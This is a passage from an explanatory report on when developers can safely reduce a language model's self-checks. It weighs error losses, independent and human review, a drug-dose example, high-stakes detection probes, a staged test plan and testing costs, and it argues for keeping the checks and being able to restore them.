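The rule favours removing a check when the loss L is small, either because mistakes are trivial or because somebody can reverse them before they do harm. A coding agent that works on a copy of a program, with a full set of tests and an undo command, can make many errors without doing much harm, but the same agent working on a live payment system can't. Somebody must also notice the error in time, so a wrong drug dose doesn't count as reversible just because a doctor could correct it later.

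A later independent check also reduces the loss from the model's errors. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the model's own check can prevent at most a tenth of the original loss. But the reviewer has to catch the errors that the model misses. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as solvers and verifiers. Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from verifying those of a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

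*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) varied only the verifier. A small model answered each question four times, and a verifier could replace the most common answer with one of the others. When the small model verified its own answers, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points across three benchmarks. When a stronger model verified them with the same instructions, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points. The stronger verifier was also a separate model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of independence from that of ability, but it shows that rechecking by the same model is a poor substitute for an outside check.

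Human review can also be a weak check. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors didn't adequately correct the errors. If reviewers catch only about 30% of errors, about 70% of the loss remains, so a hospital has little reason to drop the model's own checks.

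Other kinds of review work better. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what isn't there. Developers should measure how many errors their reviewers catch before relying on them.

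The model's tasks must also resemble the ones the developer tested. The values of p, d, r and f all change with the task, as they do between GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. They can also vary within a task. In the earlier drug-dose example, most of the model's confident errors concerned patients with kidney failure. A developer who applied the rule to average values would remove the check for these patients too, although they needed it most.

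Finally, somebody must be able to restore the checks, because any of these estimates could be wrong. A developer can easily remove a word block or a steering vector, but one who has retrained the model needs to keep the earlier version available. The people who see the errors also need a way to report them to someone who can restore the checks.

Reducing a model's self-checks can be safe if its errors would cause little loss or if a strong independent check is in place. In either case, the model's tasks must be similar to those used to estimate the risk, or the developer has no good reason to trust the estimates. The developer must also be able to restore the checks if the estimates prove wrong.

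### A drug dose in a routine message

The hardest cases are those where nobody can tell the stakes from the question. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor's office to move an appointment, mentions that the pharmacy has replaced her 5 mg tablets with 10 mg ones, and asks whether anything else changes. An AI system drafts a reply that moves the appointment and tells her to keep taking two tablets a day. This doubles her dose, but a system that sorts messages by subject would classify the exchange as scheduling.

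Systems that draft replies to patients already have a large potential workload. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies that analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live trials nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

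A developer could easily underestimate L. Suppose an error costs $1 in most messages but $50,000 in one message out of 1,000. The average loss is then about $51. With the 2% error rate and other values from the first worked case, a check is worth about 20 cents and costs one cent. A developer who looked at a typical message and set L at $1 would value the check at less than half a cent and remove it.

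An obvious solution is to check only messages detected as high-stakes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect them in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes messages, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language model tested for comparison detected 55% but used far more computation. The task may be harder in practice, because the researchers removed ambiguous messages from the test data and defined high stakes by what the text indicates. In the message about tablets, little in the text suggests danger.

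Even a 55% detection rate wouldn't justify dropping the other checks in the invented example. The undetected high-stakes messages would still bring the average loss among unflagged messages to about $24, and checking each one would be worth nearly 10 cents. A more lenient threshold would find more dangerous messages but also send many more harmless ones for checking.

The developer could instead check every draft that contains a drug name or a number of milligrams. That would take little computation, but it would miss a reply that says only "two a day". It would be safer to use the patient's record and check every reply to a patient who takes a drug for which a wrong dose is dangerous. The check would also have to cover the dose, because confirming the appointment date three times cannot reveal a dosing error.

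### An ordered test plan

A developer who wants to reduce checking can put the cheapest tests first and stop as soon as one reveals an unacceptable loss.

| Step | Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample real requests, list the worst errors that could result, and estimate the loss from each | Dangerous requests that look routine |
| 2 | Raise the token limit until the unsuppressed model normally finishes, and use that version for comparison | An apparent gain that comes only from avoiding unfinished answers |
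| 3 | Run the model with and without suppression on the same questions, repeat the unsuppressed run, and read the answers that change | Losses that an equal number of gains conceals |
| 4 | Plant errors in the model's reasoning, and restart real traces just after a mistake | A loss of detection or repair |
| 5 | Ask for a confidence level with each answer, and compare calibration for each type of question | Wrong answers that now seem certain enough to skip human review |
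| 6 | Test thousands of risky cases, and weight the errors by severity | A rise in rare serious errors |
| 7 | Release the change to a few users, keep full checking on a random sample of answers, and practise restoring it for everyone | Errors on unfamiliar tasks, and a way back that doesn't work |

Step 3 measures the quantity in square brackets in the decision rule directly, so the developer doesn't have to estimate p, d, r and f separately. This quantity is the share of answers that suppression makes wrong minus the share it makes right. If suppression makes 0.6% of answers wrong and 0.2% right, the checks it removed were preventing errors in a net 0.4% of answers. The developer can then multiply that figure by the loss from step 1 and compare the result with the value of the computation saved. Step 4 helps to explain a loss of accuracy and can reveal one that ordinary questions are too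 easy to expose.

The losses in step 1 also determine how much testing is necessary. The maker of a quiz game could reasonably go straight from step 3 to a small release. A hospital should complete step 6 before any patient receives an answer from the changed model. It should also repeat the plan whenever it switches to a new model or version, which may make different mistakes.

### When testing costs more than it saves

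This testing could easily cost more than the computation it saves. Dip and colleagues assume an illustrative price of $0.50 per million tokens. At that price, verifying MATH-500 answers selectively instead of verifying every one saves 51 cents per 1,000 requests, reducing the cost from $4.06 to $3.55.

Suppose the full plan costs $20,000, mostly to pay experts to read answers. The developer would need about 39 million requests to recover that. A service that handles a million requests a day would take 39 days, but a clinic that handles 1,000 a day would take more than a century. If the model cost 20 times as much per token, the clinic would still need more than five years, and it would probably have replaced the model by then. Faster responses also have some value, which could shorten these periods.

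The objection is therefore correct for many small users, but it is a reason to keep the checks rather than remove them without testing. A company that sells a model to thousands of clinics can spread the cost of testing over all of them. A clinic that can't get test results from the seller or afford its own tests would do better to pay for the extra tokens.
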